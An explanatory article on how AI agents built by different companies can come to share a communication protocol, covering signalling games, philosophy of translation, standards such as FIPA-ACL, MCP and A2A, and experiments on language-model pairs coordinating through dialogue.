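# How an AI agent can establish a shared protocol with an unfamiliar agent

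## What must two agents share before a message can mean anything?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal for a person or a company over many steps, using other software and exchanging messages. When one company builds both agents, its engineers decide in advance what each message will mean. Agents built by different companies may have no such agreement, in which case they have to establish a protocol (the rules by which they communicate) when they first meet or soon after. Philosophers of language worked on a version of this problem long before AI agents existed, and game theorists, computer scientists and machine-learning researchers have since taken it up.

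A simple example shows most of the difficulty. One company has built an agent that runs refrigerated lorries, and another has built an agent that assigns a warehouse's loading bays. A lorry arrives with frozen, chilled or dry goods, and only the delivery agent knows which. The warehouse has one bay for each kind. The delivery agent can send the warehouse agent a single letter, A, B or C. Both want the goods in the right bay, but neither knows what the letters mean to the other.

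A message is useful only if it reaches the other agent through a working channel and that agent can recognize it as a message, read its format, and understand its meaning.

Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication deals with channels that lose and garble signals, a problem engineers have largely solved. Shannon assumed that both ends had already agreed on a protocol, and he set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2011), Goldreich, Juba and Sudan think that for everyday tasks such as printing, misunderstanding between the two ends has since replaced the channel as the main obstacle.

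A signal can also arrive intact without anyone recognizing it as a message. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on conventions people keep with themselves, describes a woman who tips over her medicine bottle at night to remind herself later that she has taken her pill. A visitor would just think the bottle had fallen over. Silence can carry information too. If a man always writes "CER" on his shopping list when he needs cereal, a list without it means he has cereal at home. Software agents mostly avoid the problem of recognizing messages because their makers set aside a port for them, and whatever arrives there is presumably a message. Experimenters have had to take away people's equivalent of that port to see whether they can communicate without it.

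Format covers where one message ends and the next begins, which field holds the number, and who sends when. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of a computer that has an image to print but does not know the printer's file format. The cable works and the printer is ready, but the page still comes out wrong.

Misunderstandings about meaning are the hardest failures to notice. *Compatibility among Diversity* (Juba, 2013) cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999. One team's software sent values in imperial units to another team's software, which expected metric units. A program that checks only the format of a message will accept a number in the wrong unit.

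### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model of the meaning problem, the signalling game, in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a message. A receiver sees the message but not the state, and acts. Each state has one act that fits it, and both players get 1 if the receiver picks that act and 0 otherwise. The game assumes that their interests coincide completely, which makes the problem easier. If a warehouse earned more by filling its dry bay, for example, the agents would also face a problem of honesty.

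A code maps meanings to messages, here kinds of goods to letters. When the sender and receiver use the same code, they succeed in every state, and Lewis called such a pairing a signalling system. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) notes that some researchers now call it a communication protocol. Engineers usually use "protocol" to cover the format and the order of turns as well as the code.

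With three kinds of goods and three letters there are six codes.

| Code | Frozen | Chilled | Dry | Kinds of goods on which it agrees with code 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | 3 |
| 2 | A | C | B | 1 |
| 3 | B | A | C | 1 |
| 4 | B | C | A | 0 |
| 5 | C | A | B | 0 |
| 6 | C | B | A | 1 |

Suppose the delivery agent uses code 1 and the warehouse agent uses code 4. A lorry arrives full of frozen fish. The delivery agent sends A, which means dry goods in code 4, so the fish goes to the dry bay. With these codes, the two agents will misdirect every lorry.

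In general, n states and n messages allow n! codes (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), all equally good so long as both sides use the same one. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (Dassiou and Glycopantis, 2013) gives the number of codes for m messages and n states as m!/(m − n)!, so two extra letters would increase the warehouse's possible codes from six to sixty.

If two strangers each pick one of the n! codes at random, and all states are equally likely, they succeed with probability 1/n, which is what the receiver would get by ignoring the message and guessing. For any given state, the receiver's code is equally likely to attach the sender's message to any of the n states, so the chance that it attaches it to the right one is 1/n. Over all n states, the two codes therefore agree on exactly one state on average. The table shows the same average, since the entries in its last column sum to six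 over six codes. The average overlap is still one state when the vocabulary is larger, so the success rate falls. With ten states, there are 3,628,800 possible codes and strangers succeed 10% of the time.

When some states are much more common than others, believing a stranger can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose a receiver must open the right bay for each lorry, there are two kinds of goods, and nine lorries in ten carry frozen goods. A receiver that trusts an unknown sender has to guess which of two possible codes the sender is using, so it is right half the time, compared with 90% if it always opens the frozen bay. *David Lewis in the Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) describes arrangements of this kind as pooling equilibria, in which the receiver makes the same guess whatever it hears, the sender's messages carry no information, and neither can do better by changing alone.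 A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that two agents understand each other.

The confidence an agent needs also depends on how much harm a mismatch would do. Lewis describes coordination problems in which a mismatch does so much harm that a player should join in only if they are more than 90% confident in the other player. A stranger's letter that is right one time in three justifies far less confidence than that.

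### Why cleverer agents do no better

A convention, in Lewis's sense, is one of several workable solutions, and people keep to it because they expect others to. Driving on the right is a convention, and so is any code in the table. In his foreword to Lewis's book, the philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that the syllable "big" could just as well have meant "small".

Because of this arbitrariness, the agents cannot choose a code by reasoning alone. Suppose the delivery agent has found an argument for code 1 that rests only on the payoffs, the probabilities and the rationality of its counterpart. Swapping the names of letters A and B throughout leaves the game unchanged, so the argument is still sound, but it now supports code 3. An argument that works equally well for every code gives no reason to choose any of them. Dassiou and Glycopantis report a related point from the economist Ariel Rubinstein,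 that renaming the actions in a game does not change its solutions, which makes communication awkward to model in game theory.

Lewis explains the difficulty in terms of expectations. Suppose two people want to meet but cannot talk. Each should go where the other will go. To predict that, each has to reproduce the other's reasoning, which depends on where the other expects them to go, and so on. If one of them already has an expectation at some level of this chain, they can reason from it to a decision, but the reasoning does not supply the expectation.

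Intelligence helps when there is only one solution to find. Lewis considered finite two-player games in which the players' interests coincide completely and there is a single equilibrium (a combination of choices that no player would want to alter alone). He proved that in these games at least one action is a bad choice whatever the other player does. The players can rule it out, look for the next, and continue until each has one action left. This procedure cannot reduce six equally good codes to one.

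If the warehouse ran the same model as the lorries, however, both ends might break the tie in the same arbitrary way, such as alphabetically, and succeed at once. Their common origin would help them, and two unfamiliar agents could not count on that advantage even if they were far more capable.

### What can break the tie

Lewis considers agreement an especially effective way to coordinate, because each party sees the other commit and sees that the other has seen it. But the parties need a language to make the agreement. Quine had used this point to argue against the idea that language rests on convention, since people would already have needed a language to make the first agreement. Software agents avoid this problem if their makers have published a common message set (the list of messages a protocol allows) or if both agents can use English.

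Agents can learn a code from feedback without already sharing a language. If the warehouse agent learns after each delivery what the lorry held, and the delivery agent sticks to its code, the warehouse agent can identify which of the six codes is in use after one load of frozen goods and one of chilled. Bruner and colleagues tested a harder version on students in 20 sessions, each with six senders and six receivers. A computer changed the pairs every round, so nobody could settle a code with one fixed partner. The symbols had no meaning beforehand. After each round, the players learned which symbol the computer had shown, which signal the sender had chosen and what the receiver had guessed. In the simplest game, with two equally likely states, groups quickly developed shared meanings.

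They were less likely to do so with three states, or when one state was much more common than the other. With three states, a pair can settle on messages that identify one state perfectly but don't distinguish between the other two. Such a pair is right two times in three, and neither member can do better by changing strategy alone. Bruner and colleagues cite computer simulations of the three-state game in which 4.7% of starting points led to this outcome.

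Differences between the messages themselves may also favour one code. In experiments by the economist Thomas Schelling, which Lewis reports, people who couldn't communicate often did much better than chance at matching each other's choices, because they chose whichever option stood out. Robert van Rooy, in *Signalling games select Horn strategies*, applies the signalling game to a similar pattern in language, where plain expressions tend to go with ordinary meanings and roundabout ones with unusual meanings. For example, someone who hears that Miss X "produced a series of sounds" close to the score, rather than that she sang, concludes that something was wrong with the singing.

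Such a difference can help agents settle on a code. Suppose 70% of lorries carry frozen goods and 30% carry dry goods, and sending one message carries a penalty of 0.1 while sending the other carries none. Using the penalty-free message for frozen goods gives an average penalty of 0.03 per delivery, and the reverse code gives 0.07. An agent can therefore reason its way to the first code, provided its counterpart is working from the same penalties and frequencies. Schelling's subjects similarly had to notice the same contrasts, as people often do. Whether systems from two different makers do too would need testing.

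An agent can also watch its counterpart deal with others and treat what it sees as precedent. But a precedent fits more than one rule. In an example from Lewis, I call you, we are cut off, and I call back. The next day you call me and we are cut off again. The precedent could mean that I should call back, as I did before, or that you should, because you made the original call this time. More cases can rule out one of these readings, but others will always remain. Lewis thinks precedent works among people only because they mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the rest.

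### Quine's objection, and a way round it

Quine took this worry much further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thought experiment, in which a linguist has to translate a wholly unknown language from behaviour alone. A rabbit runs by and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests the guess by pointing to another rabbit, and later to an owl, and noting whether the speaker agrees. The speaker's answers all fit the guess, but they would have been the same if "gavagai" meant an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage of a rabbit's life, because a rabbit, its attached parts and its stages are always present together. Pointing at the ear, then at the foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that doesn't help, because the linguist has had to translate "the same as" too,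 and the phrase may mean "part of the same rabbit as".

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves every theory underdetermined, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that once we adopt a theory of nature, it settles the facts about trees but still leaves translation open. Philosophers remain divided over this, and over whether better questions could make the ear-and-foot test work. Even if Quine's conclusion is too strong, his example shows a problem for two agents, since behaviour can fit several accounts of what a counterpart's messages mean. Quine never denied that people translate well enough in practice. They choose among possible translations on practical grounds, for instance by assuming that the speaker, like them, thinks in terms of whole rabbits.

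Juba responds to this argument by changing the aim. Learning a counterpart's entire codebook is impossible in full generality, so an agent should aim only to bring about some effect in the world, and practically any natural communication problem can be put in that form. Goldreich and colleagues also tie a message's meaning to the goal it achieves, citing Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out "slab!" and an assistant who brings one. They prove that an agent able to sense whether it is making progress towards its goal can succeed with any counterpart capable of helping someone. On this view, the delivery agent needs to get the fish into the frozen bay but doesn't need to learn the warehouse agent's concept of "frozen".

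Agents can succeed at a task without settling everything a message means, and some of the remaining ambiguity can do harm later. Anything the speaker does with a rabbit also involves its attached parts, so no task suffers if the linguist mistakes one meaning for the other. Other ambiguities are harmless only while conditions stay the same. The warehouse agent may read the letter A as "these goods are frozen" or as "open bay 1". Every delivery succeeds on either reading as long as bay 1 is the frozen bay. If the warehouse moves its freezer to bay 2, the agent will send the fish to the freezer under the first reading but to bay 1 under the second.

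## What does a message set fixed in advance settle?

The usual way to give two unfamiliar agents a shared code is to publish one before they meet. If the makers of the delivery agent and the warehouse agent both follow a standard in which A means frozen goods, the fish reaches the right bay on the first delivery, and neither agent has to learn anything about the other.

Real standards rarely list every meaning a message can have. Those now used for AI agents specify the message format and the order of turns in detail, but include fields where the sender can write anything. Earlier standards tried to define more of the meanings in advance.

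### KQML and FIPA-ACL

In the early 1990s, researchers developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) so that software agents could exchange information. Each KQML message has a label for what the sender is doing, such as "ask" or "tell". KQML's successor, the Agent Communication Language (ACL), came from a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes ACL as the first organized effort to standardize communication across the wider agent community. ACL has labels such as "inform" and "request", and it builds on speech-act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats an utterance as an act, like a promise or an order.

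Suppose one agent wants another to book a flight. Under FIPA-ACL, it sends a message labelled "request", with fields for the sender, the receiver and the content. Another field, "ontology", names the vocabulary that defines the words in the content. That vocabulary might define a flight as something with an origin, a destination and a departure time. The field holds only the vocabulary's name, so someone must first write the vocabulary, and the makers of both agents must build it into their software. FIPA-ACL therefore defines what a request is but leaves the meaning of "flight" to a separate agreement.

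FIPA defined the labels by the agents' mental states. An agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes it and does not think the other already has a view on it. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe it too. An agent may "request" an act only if it does not think the receiver already intends to do it. These definitions are precise, but nobody can check from outside whether an agent meets them, because an honest agent, a lying agent and a short script that has no beliefs can all send the same message. A test laboratory could confirm little more than that the message's fields were in order.

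*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, attributes the limited use of both languages mainly to the ontologies. People had to write them by hand, and they were too rigid for open-ended settings and awkward to connect to web services. The uncheckable definitions probably also limited the languages' use.

### Calling a booking tool through MCP

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI agents to tools and data. The agent's software is the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server. Suppose a traveller tells her agent, "Book a flight to Springfield on Friday", and the agent connects to an airline's MCP server for the first time.

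The two programs first need a common version of the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) names its versions by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. In older versions, the client and server began with a handshake to settle the version for the whole session. MCP's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) explains that the handshake has been removed. Every request now includes its version, and the server accepts or rejects each request separately. A server that does not support the version must return an error listing the ones it does, so that the client can choose one and try again. To check beforehand, a client can send a discovery request, which every server on the new version must answer.

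The client and server also declare which optional features, or extensions, they support, such as one for handling long-running tasks. If only one side supports an extension, that side must either fall back on the core protocol or reject the request with an error. The first message or two therefore settle which rules both programs follow, but nothing about flights.

The agent next asks for the server's list of tools and finds one named book_flight, an example from Yuan and colleagues. The listing includes a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable specification of the inputs. If the schema requires a destination and a date in a set format, software can reject a call that leaves out the date. The schema does not specify whether book_flight buys a ticket or only holds a seat, or whether sending the same call twice books two seats. Yuan and colleagues point out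 that MCP has no mechanism to ensure that both sides understand a booking the same way.

With a stricter schema, the airline would know which Springfield the agent means. If the tool accepts only three-letter airport codes, the agent has to choose between SPI, in Illinois, and SGF, in Missouri, before it calls the tool. But the agent may still guess wrong about where the traveller wants to go.

If the tool accepts city names, the server may have to ask for clarification. In the current version of the protocol, the server can respond to a call with "input required" and a list of questions, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement quotes a manager at Supabase, a database company, who wants to use this feature to have customers confirm the cost of a new project before a tool creates it.

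A survey by Yuan and colleagues, which predates this version of MCP, gives the protocol the lowest of three possible scores for clarification, maintaining shared context and verification. The clarification score now looks too harsh, but a server can request clarification only if it detects an ambiguity. A server that picks the first Springfield in an alphabetical list of states will sell a ticket to Illinois and return a well-formed result, even if the customer meant a different Springfield.

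### Delegating the booking through A2A

The main standard for communicating with another agent, rather than a tool, is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025. Its designers assume that the other agent is opaque. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* explains that the client can't see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan.

Suppose the traveller's agent hands the booking to a travel company's agent. The traveller's agent first fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a file describing the agent that companies publish at a standard location on their websites. The card lists the available connections in order of preference, each with its protocol version, and the traveller's agent takes the first one it can use. The card also specifies how a client must prove its identity and which file formats the company's agent accepts and returns. Ordinary software can act on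 all of this without interpreting prose.

The list of skills on the card needs interpreting, because the agent's maker can word the descriptions freely. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for A2A 1.0, requires each skill to have an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and allows example requests. Google Cloud calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept", covering things the agent is likely to succeed at. "Books flights" could mean that the agent buys tickets, or that it finds some and sends links. Ghumare thinks the example requests are closer to product copy than to documentation. The card's technical entries leave less room for interpretation. For example, if a card does not offer push notifications, the agent must return a specific error to any client that asks for them.

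The client then sends a message. A2A requires the message to have an identifier and to show whether it comes from the client or the agent. The sender can also attach it to an existing task. Each part of the content holds text, a file, a link or structured data. The request can be a single text part that reads "Book a flight to Springfield on Friday". Structured data would be easier to parse, but A2A defines no field for a destination, so the client would have to invent one or rely on a further agreement.

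The agent can answer at once or create a task, which then passes through some of these states:

| State | Definition in A2A 1.0 | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | The travel agent confirms that it has the request |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | It searches for flights |
| Input required | The agent needs more information to proceed | It asks which Springfield |
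| Authentication required | The agent needs credentials to proceed | It asks for access to the traveller's airline account |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully | It returns a ticket |
| Failed | The task has finished with an error | The airline's system breaks down during payment |
| Cancelled | The task has ended early | The traveller changes her mind |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task | It doesn't sell flights on that route |

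"Input required" gives the agent a standard way to ask its question, and Yuan and colleagues count A2A among the few protocols that explicitly support clarification. The states are also easier to check than FIPA's beliefs. The last four are final, for instance, so anyone reading a log could spot an agent that carried on with a finished task.

But the log would not show whether the "completed" state was accurate. The travel company's agent sets that state by its own standard of success. The traveller's agent learns that the task is over and receives the ticket, but it still has to check the airport and date. Yuan and colleagues rate A2A's support for verification as only partial.

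### When the standard itself changes

A message set fixed in advance helps only if both sides have the same version. A2A's maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and its changes break software written for the previous version, 0.3. The state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and the sender's role "user" became "ROLE_USER". Message parts lost the "kind" label that marked them as text, file or data. The agent's address moved to a different place on the Agent Card. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* warns developers that the new format affects every parser they have written. Most of the meanings stayed the same, so an old agent and a new one are in much the same position as the lorry and the warehouse with their different codes.

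They are likely to notice sooner, though. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports a test in which an old client and a new client each tried an old server, a new server with default settings, and a new server configured to support both versions. Five of the six combinations worked, and the new client automatically translated its messages for the old server. The old client failed with the default new server. It downloaded the Agent Card, didn't find the address in the expected place, and stopped with an error before sending any messages.

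A failure like that does far less harm than frozen fish in the dry bay. But the agent in these tests only returned a fixed greeting and never created a task, so the results don't show how old software handles the renamed states. For example, a home-made client that ignores unfamiliar states could keep waiting for "completed" after the travel agent had issued the ticket and sent "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED". If the client then gave up and booked elsewhere, the traveller would have two tickets.

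According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, a mismatch can pass unnoticed when a client supports only the new version and a server only the old ones. The server may reject the request or not respond, but it may also use the old rules to carry out a request that is valid in both versions. For programs on the same machine, the documentation therefore advises clients to send the discovery request first, so that the connection fails cleanly. The reverse pairing, an old client with a server that supports only the new version, fails every time. Developers can easily end up with this pairing because the official TypeScript client still opens with the old handshake unless they change a setting, according to MCP's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

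Upgrades also reach different companies at different times. The A2A project maintains software kits for six programming languages, and the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification froze. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Alpha1* announced the first trial version of 1.0 for Java, which deliberately left out compatibility with 0.3. Google's Gemini Enterprise platform keeps its own copy of each registered Agent Card, so a company that upgrades its agent has to update that copy too. MCP's maintainers have responded to such problems with a rule that features marked for removal normally stay for at least another twelve months.

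### Who runs the standards, and who uses them

A2A and MCP now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250, and its backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

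MCP's maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports over 150 supporting organizations and lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the cloud providers that have built A2A into their platforms. Neither number measures how many agents are ready to deal with an unfamiliar agent. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and a company can support a standard without opening any of its agents to outsiders.

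Published Agent Cards are a better sign of that. Lane's *Criteo Publishes A Docs Generated A2A Card* (2026) compared three advertising companies in November 2026 and found a card at Criteo but none at The Trade Desk or Taboola. A picture caption in Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) gives usage as "only 5 of 22 AI firms", but it doesn't name the firms or define use, so the figure can't serve as an adoption rate.

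Agents may also follow different standards altogether. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists around ten, including three abbreviated ACP. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told her that organizations were engaged in a "land grab". Agents that follow rival standards still need somebody to write a translator between them.

### Known messages, unknown behaviour

Even if a standard covered every message two agents might need, each would still have to work out how the other behaves. The traveller's agent can interpret "input required", but it can't predict whether this particular travel agent will ask before spending money or only when it is stuck.

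*Communicating with Unknown Teammates* (Barrett, Agmon and colleagues, 2014) studies a simple form of this problem in ad hoc teams, whose members share a goal but have not prepared together. Its human examples are a pick-up football match and the response to an accident.

The task is a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms", without knowing their average payouts. Trying an unfamiliar arm may reveal a better option or waste a turn. In the team version, several agents play and can exchange a limited amount of information, so each agent has to decide when a message is worth sending. News of a good arm helps the team only if a teammate acts on it.

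Barrett and colleagues proved that an agent can solve this problem in polynomial time if it knows the set of possible teammates, meaning that the computation time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In their experiments, the agent also cooperated with various teammates whose behaviour it did not know, even when its models of them were imperfect.

The proof's condition is hard to meet because nobody has a full list of the ways another company's agent might behave. The experiments are closer to a real first meeting, but a bandit problem has only a few choices and a clear score. A travel agent can fail in ways that neither side thought to measure.

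### How much to standardize

A common protocol saves companies engineering work. If ten travel agencies have to work with twenty airlines without one, their engineers may need to write 200 separate connections. With one, each of the thirty companies implements it once. The AI agents spend no time on trial and error, and a mistake in the format produces an error message that an engineer can trace. Software can also check an unfamiliar agent's messages against a schema without trusting that agent. A learning method is unlikely to do better on anything the standard covers.

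The Agentic AI Foundation concedes that a generic model of tasks cannot define every rule for commerce and financial services, so it puts specialized rules in extensions. An agent lists the extensions it supports on its card. If it marks one as required, the client must understand that extension before the two can continue. An airline extension could define what "refundable" means and require a price in a stated currency.

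Extensions bring back part of the problem that hindered KQML and FIPA-ACL. Somebody has to write and maintain each vocabulary, and two agents benefit only if both their makers have adopted it. Where no extension exists, developers fill the gap with instructions to the model and custom adapters. Yuan and colleagues regard these workarounds as a hidden drawback because they make systems harder to maintain and less able to work with others.

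Standardizing a term makes sense if its meaning is stable and a mistake would have serious consequences. Airport codes, dates and currencies qualify, and so does whether a call spends money. Standardizing makes much less sense for requests that few people will make. For example, nobody will write an extension for a traveller who will accept a stopover only if she can visit her sister during it.

Sander and colleagues expect several layers of protocols to coexist in the long run, because no single protocol is likely to be versatile, efficient and easy to adopt at once. Two of the nine protocols they classified already let agents negotiate a message format when they meet. Even under A2A, though, the traveller's agent can explain about the sister in a text part. A travel agent built on a language model can probably understand it, but the A2A standard gives the client no way to check that it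 has.

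## Can language-model agents agree on a protocol by talking?

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so two agents built on them usually share English before they meet. The delivery agent can write "frozen fish" instead of choosing between six codes for its letters, and a warehouse agent that also runs on a language model will almost certainly understand. If the two need something better suited to the job than English, such as a compact format for a thousand deliveries a day, they can use English to agree on it.

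Agents will need to be able to agree on a protocol by talking even where standards such as A2A and MCP exist, because no standard covers every request. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) add in *The Collaboration Gap* that nobody can force agents with different owners to follow a standard.

But English leaves many small conventions unspecified. For example, which bay is "the second bay from the left" depends on whether the speaker is facing the building or the yard. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) notes that formal agent languages tried to avoid such misreadings, and asks how agents that rely on natural language will avoid them.

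### Grounding

People agree on a protocol through grounding, an exchange in which two parties check that they understand a message the same way. The term comes from a 1991 paper by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. As *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) summarizes their idea, the parties need only enough mutual belief for their current purposes, not certainty.

Suppose the warehouse says "second bay from the left" and the driver replies, "The one by the fuel pump?" If the warehouse says yes, they have grounded the phrase. A reply of "OK" would have been much weaker evidence that they meant the same bay, because a driver with the wrong bay in mind would have said it too. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues that found language models check this way less than people do and tend to presume common ground instead of building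 it.

### Two agents in a maze

Davidson and colleagues tested how well 32 models could work together without a prescribed format. Their main task was a maze on a 6×6 grid, with a wall density of 30% and an average route of seven to nine steps. Each of two agents received a text map with about half the cells replaced by question marks. Together, the two maps showed every cell. The agents had to agree on each move before making it, could take only one step at a time, and had up to 50 turns. They could write whatever they liked, apart from a set phrase to use on reaching the goal.

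Another model, GPT-4.1, read each transcript and extracted the moves the agents had agreed on. A program then interpreted those moves under many possible coordinate systems and kept the most favourable result, so in most cases an unusual notation did not hurt a pair's result, provided both agents used it.

The main score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance from the pair's last valid position to the goal. A pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route would score 0.75. The researchers also counted how often a pair found a complete, correct route.

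Half the models were close to perfect when working alone with the whole map. About a third did significantly worse when a single agent got the map as two halves, which tested whether combining them was the hard part. When two copies of the same model each got one half, almost every model did worse than it had alone, often by a wide margin.

Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99 on average and found a complete route 97% of the time, while two copies of GPT-4.1 scored 0.55 and found one 23% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini could solve these mazes alone, but two copies of it scored 0.39 and found a complete route about 1% of the time. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, lost an especially large share of their ability when paired.

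Some of the losses come from the test itself. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the instructions didn't clearly forbid but the grading program counted as failure. The prompt also told the agents they were being timed and should "hurry up". The solo prompt had the same line, but the pressure may have hurt the pairs more, because an agent working alone doesn't have to check a partner's understanding.

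### Row first or column first?

In one dialogue, two copies of Grok 3 misunderstood each other despite sharing a language. The first agent described its map in coordinates that put the row first, but didn't say so. The second agent put the column first. When the first agent reported that (1, 2) was open, it meant row 1, column 2, but the second agent read this as column 1, row 2, where its own map showed a wall.

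The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) did not reveal the mismatch because their coordinates are the same in either order. On a 6×6 grid, this is true of only the six cells on the diagonal. The agents could have exposed the problem by also describing any of the other 30 in words, for example "(1, 2), just to the right of the start". The first agent had also misread its own map and reported (2, 1) as open, so the pair had two errors to correct.

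An opening message from OpenAI's o3 model shows how to avoid this. It gives the size of the grid, numbers the rows and columns from 0, explains the symbols and prints everything o3 can see. It then states the start and the goal, proposes moving "Down to (1,0)", and asks the other agent to confirm that the cell is open and to report what it can see nearby. The proposal gives both a direction and a coordinate. If the other agent put the column first, it would read (1,0) as a step to the right, which contradicts "Down".

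GPT-4.1 mini's opening message explained the symbols, but it didn't propose a coordinate system or say clearly where the agent was.

To see whether such openings help more generally, Davidson and colleagues had language models label dialogues from 53 pairings. The labels recorded whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and tried to merge them, and how early they did so. Pairings that did more of this grounding scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for those that moved step by step, but planning ahead didn't measurably help agents that had done no grounding. The researchers adjusted for model strength, but a correlation can't prove that grounding caused the success.

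### Who speaks first

When Davidson and colleagues paired different models, the result often depended on which one opened the conversation.

| Models X and Y | X opens | Y opens | Two copies of X | Two copies of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
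| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Some of these averages rest on as few as 50 dialogues, so differences below about 0.1 may be chance. The gap for o3 and GPT-4.1 mini is too large to be chance, and the transcripts suggest a reason. When GPT-4.1 mini opened the dialogue, o3 partly copied its style. o3 still proposed a coordinate system, but looked only for the next step instead of trying to establish the whole map. When o3 opened, GPT-4.1 mini adopted its coordinates.

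Following whoever speaks first quickly breaks a tie between equally good conventions, but it works less well when the first speaker's convention is vague.

Agents from different makers may have more trouble agreeing. In the last row of the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini did slightly worse together than either did with a copy of itself. More generally, the odds of any disagreement were about 40% lower when both agents ran the same model. But running the same model doesn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.48 with its own copy, compared with 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Gemini model opened.

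Disagreement can also be useful. In one dialogue, Grok 3 mini proposed a correct move and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected. Grok 3 mini reviewed what each map showed and asked whether Gemini agreed, and Gemini found its mistake. In another dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and wrongly corrected GPT-4.1, which went along with the error.

If the opening matters so much, a company could start with its best model and then switch to a cheaper one, which Davidson and colleagues call relay inference. They let o3 and a weaker model talk for two, four, six or eight turns, then replaced o3 with another copy of the weaker model. They ran at least 100 dialogues for each pairing and handover point. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When o3 wrote that message, it had seen only its own half of the maze, so it couldn't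 have passed on a full solution. It had supplied a coordinate system and a starting point that the weaker model could use.

In the reverse experiment, two weak models started and o3 joined later. The longer the weak models had been talking, the less o3 could improve the result, probably because it imitated them.

### Do newer models still have the problem?

The leading models in this study, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, now have newer successors. GPT-5 had already nearly closed the gap on 6×6 mazes, and it lost little on 8×8 and 10×10 grids, where the other models tested did considerably worse. Today's best models would probably solve these mazes easily.

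Other tasks may still cause trouble. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested 11 models on 32 tasks, including mazes, family trees and meeting schedules. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the more recent DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On average, two copies of the same model working together scored 28% lower than one copy working alone with all the information. The weakest models lost about half their score. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the strongest models lost some.

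Sun and colleagues also gave both halves of the information to one agent, which kept 93–99% of its full score. A single agent could therefore combine the two partial views easily, and most of the loss came from the conversation.

Failed pairs often stated things neither agent had seen, or didn't ask for facts only the partner had. Many accepted an answer without working through it again, or never wrote down what they jointly knew. In one maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro printed a combined map with a wall at (3, 4), then described (3, 4) as open while checking its route. It declared the maze solved in the same message, before its partner could object.

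The researchers then added four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to give a source for each factual claim, ask their partner a specific question early on, and list the combined facts before proposing an answer. Neither agent could end the task until the other had redone the working. Together, these instructions recovered about 38% of the lost score. Dialogues became shorter on average, though individual messages grew longer. On mazes and other spatial tasks, almost all the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the instruction to redo the working.

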